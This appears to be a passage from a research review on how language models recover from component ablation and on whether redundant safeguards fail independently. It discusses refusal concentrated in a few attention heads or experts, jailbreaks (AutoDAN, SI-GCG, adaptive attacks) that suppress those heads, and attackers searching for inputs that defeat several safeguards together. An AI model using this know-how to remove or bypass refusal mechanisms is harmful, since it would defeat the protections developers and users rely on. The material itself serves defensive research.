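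The two results are compatible, because a model can spread its work over many experts and still rely on a few of them for one behaviour. The studies also used mostly different models. However, the usage formula in *SAFEX* counts one expert per layer for each token, so the specialisation results based on it could have the same weakness as the top-ranked count, and the disabling experiment is stronger evidence.

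Even if safety experts exist, they do not make a model modular in the way GRAM does. The router has no labels for keeping harmful requests in one place, and every expert still depends on shared attention heads and a shared residual stream. Concentrating refusal in a few experts also makes it easier to remove. A virology module is meant to be removable, but refusal has to survive attempts to remove it, so a refusal module would need a backup elsewhere in the model.

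## Do models have backups, and would deliberate redundancy help?

Language models already recover from some kinds of damage, although nobody designed them to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled the attention heads one layer at a time by replacing their output with the output from a different prompt. When they disabled the heads in layer 18 in one example, the heads in layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

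Researchers measure this recovery by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the next token's score, with all later components held fixed. The total effect is how much the score falls when researchers remove the component and let later ones respond. If a component has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In the DeepMind model's middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score.

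This ability is surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use. Earlier researchers had credited dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but DeepMind trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can work without them, but they describe this as conjecture.

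Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text instead of factual statements. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They also noticed informally that heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have backups. If that is generally true, some of the most widely shared components lack backups.

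### Two mechanisms of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. The first is the rescaling step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains becomes larger. If z is the original score of the correct token and Δd is the change in the head's direct effect, the score changes by

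(S/S′ − 1)z + (S/S′)Δd

For example, suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons in later MLP blocks partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the score falls by only 0.3. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the single most important of the last block's 11,008 neurons often made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect. That neuron varied from prompt to prompt.

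Neither mechanism provides a backup. In the anti-erasure example, the head's net contribution was only 0.3 to begin with, and no other component took over its work when it was removed.

Some heads do seem to be real backups. In the indirect object identification task, other heads start copying the right name when researchers remove the mover heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding such heads by removing the main heads, then ranking the others by how much more their removal matters once the main heads are gone. The method recovered the known backups for this task, and the researchers also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

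### Repair or a change of dose?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components always oppose an earlier one in proportion to the strength of its signal. Ablation changes that strength, so the opposition changes too. In their account, this explains apparent self-repair without any reaction to damage.

In one study, researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that strongly influenced the verdict. Swapping these neurons' activations between the two statements reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

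The researchers then varied the core signal gradually. If a is a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ is its activation on the other, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and −1 swaps them. At each dose, they measured how much various later directions contributed to the verdict. A backup that switched on when the signal was lost would stay at its usual level until some threshold and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed a nearly straight line:

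E(λ) = b + γλ

Directions with a negative γ, called counterweights, oppose the core neurons' signal, while those with a positive γ pass it on. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, typically to within 9% of a direction's range.

An ordinary ablation can therefore deliver a very different dose from the one a researcher intends. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which goes well past a swap, and a dose of +3 on the false statement, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Differences like this could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

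The straight lines are good evidence against a switch-like backup in this task. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question, and they chose directions associated with words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be unusual. In the circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may have a different explanation. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. This differs from Rushing and Nanda's conclusion, possibly because swapping a neuron's activation shortens the residual stream less than removing a head does.

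### Backup against removal and backup against attack

Even a genuine backup may fail against an attack, because it often depends on the same information as the component it replaces. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the mover heads normally read, the backups began copying names too. Both groups apparently respond to the same signal. Deleting the mover heads leaves that signal intact for the backups, but a prompt that corrupts it could cause errors in both.

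Jailbreaks can affect many components at once. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined affected the eight leading refusal heads, and it would probably have affected a ninth that took its information from the same place. Ablating heads one at a time therefore tests protection against hardware faults and changes to the weights, but it is a poor test of protection against prompts.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

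Refusal needs backups within the model, unlike a removable GRAM module. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to train such backups into four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

The researchers ranked each model's attention heads by how strongly their outputs affected the refusal direction, then disabled more and more of the highest-ranked ones. Disabling a small fraction of the heads made the models give many more harmful answers. In Llama-2, several kinds of jailbreak also reduced the combined signal from the eight highest-ranked heads, although different attacks weakened different heads.

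To spread refusal more widely, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful requests. During this training, they switched off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubled the outputs of those left on, which kept the average signal the same. The model could not rely on any particular head, since that head would be missing about half the time. They also trained it on its own answers to harmless requests with every head on. The full objective was to minimise

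0.2 × (loss on harmful requests) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless requests)

After training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers disabled heads, and the models resisted jailbreaks better. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training. AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA evolve readable prompts, SI-GCG optimises suffixes, and the adaptive attack searches at random for text that makes the model more likely to comply.

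| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The measured side effects were small. Llama-3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and Llama-2's score on a set of science questions fell from 44.2% to 41.7%. Most other scores changed by less. Llama-2 refused 81.1% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 79.1%, while the other three models refused slightly fewer. However, switching off heads less often, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, could make the models overfit and noticeably reduce their other abilities.

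These gains are large, but they may not all come from redundancy. The main results compare the trained models only with the originals, and the training also gave each model extra practice at refusing. Chua and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on safety data could prevent many jailbreaks by itself. Training a model on the same examples with all its heads on would show how much switching heads off adds.

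The new redundancy is also limited to heads. Huang and colleagues identified the important heads by their effect on a single refusal direction, so the additional heads may all write along that direction. If so, someone able to edit the model's activations could still remove all their contributions at once.

### Programs written independently

If the parts of one model share too much circuitry, a developer could use several models and compare their answers. Software engineers developed a similar idea in the 1970s, called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The approach assumes that independently written programs fail independently.

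*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

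The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Given how often each program failed, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure if the programs had failed independently. The difference was far too large to be chance.

Some pairs' failures were much more strongly correlated than this average suggests. One California program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed. The California program failed 936 times in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures in a million tests.

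About half of the faults involved more than one program, but programs can share a mistake and still fail mostly on different tests. Some programmers forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the vertex can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when rounding mattered. This caused at least 71 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests.

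Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were simply harder, so different people made similar mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures. The original experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

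N-version programming has become more practical because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). But if the same model writes every version, the versions may share errors caused by that model's misunderstandings as well as by the difficulty of the problem.

### Which language models fail differently?

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

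Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Part of the accuracy effect could come from errors in the answer key, where the best models would tend to be marked wrong together. In a separate comparison of 349 open models, having the same developer added 6.6 points and having the same architecture added 7.6. Developer and model family are useful clues, but choosing models that differ in both does not ensure that they fail independently.

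Shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and marked another model's answer right if it matched the judge's. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, because they accepted wrong answers that they had also given.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide in the patterns of the text that models write. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the answers with a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

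(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Texts that share patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. For example, if two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 160 bytes together, the distance is (160 − 100)/120, or 0.5. Some of this distance only reflects how often each character appears. The researchers therefore scrambled each text's bytes, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled one.

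They then tested whether this measure predicted how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that were further apart shared fewer errors, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their open-ended answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the correlation was negative on every benchmark. Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were 48% less common among the most distant fifth of pairs than among the closest fifth. Similarity in meaning alone was a poor predictor.

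A signal in ordinary text that carries over to unrelated tests is useful because a developer can measure it without access to a model's weights. But a correlation of −0.216 is weak, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The result also depends on correcting for character frequencies, because without that correction, greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failures. The method compares outputs, so it cannot show that two models work differently inside.

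The study also does not show that text patterns are a better guide than company or family labels. Tieman and Markou describe such labels as weak proxies, citing Kim and colleagues among others, but their main analysis did not compare the two. They also leave open whether choosing distant models would make a group more reliable. Researchers could test this directly by building some groups using the distance measure and others using labels, then comparing how often each group fails.

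### When another copy helps

An additional safeguard is useful only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Under the beta-factor model, if each safeguard misses 5% of harmful requests and a fifth of those failures have a common cause, no number of copies can lower the joint failure rate below 1%. Halving the shared fraction would lower the joint failure rate of two safeguards to 0.70%.

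In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, replacing a copy with a separately trained model removed only about a fifth of the excess joint failures. A safeguard that uses different information, such as Yin and colleagues' jailbreak detector, may be a better choice.

Independent safeguards can also block more harmless requests from ordinary users. Suppose two safeguards each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, and either one can stop an answer. Together they block 9.75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 5% if they always make the same mistakes. Blocking a request only when both safeguards flag it would reduce false alarms, but a harmful request would then get through if either one missed it.

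Testing can reveal strong correlations, as it did for Knight and Leveson, but it cannot easily confirm independence when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same request one time in ten billion. A developer would need tens of billions of test requests to check that figure, and the result would not cover an attacker who searches for requests that defeat both.
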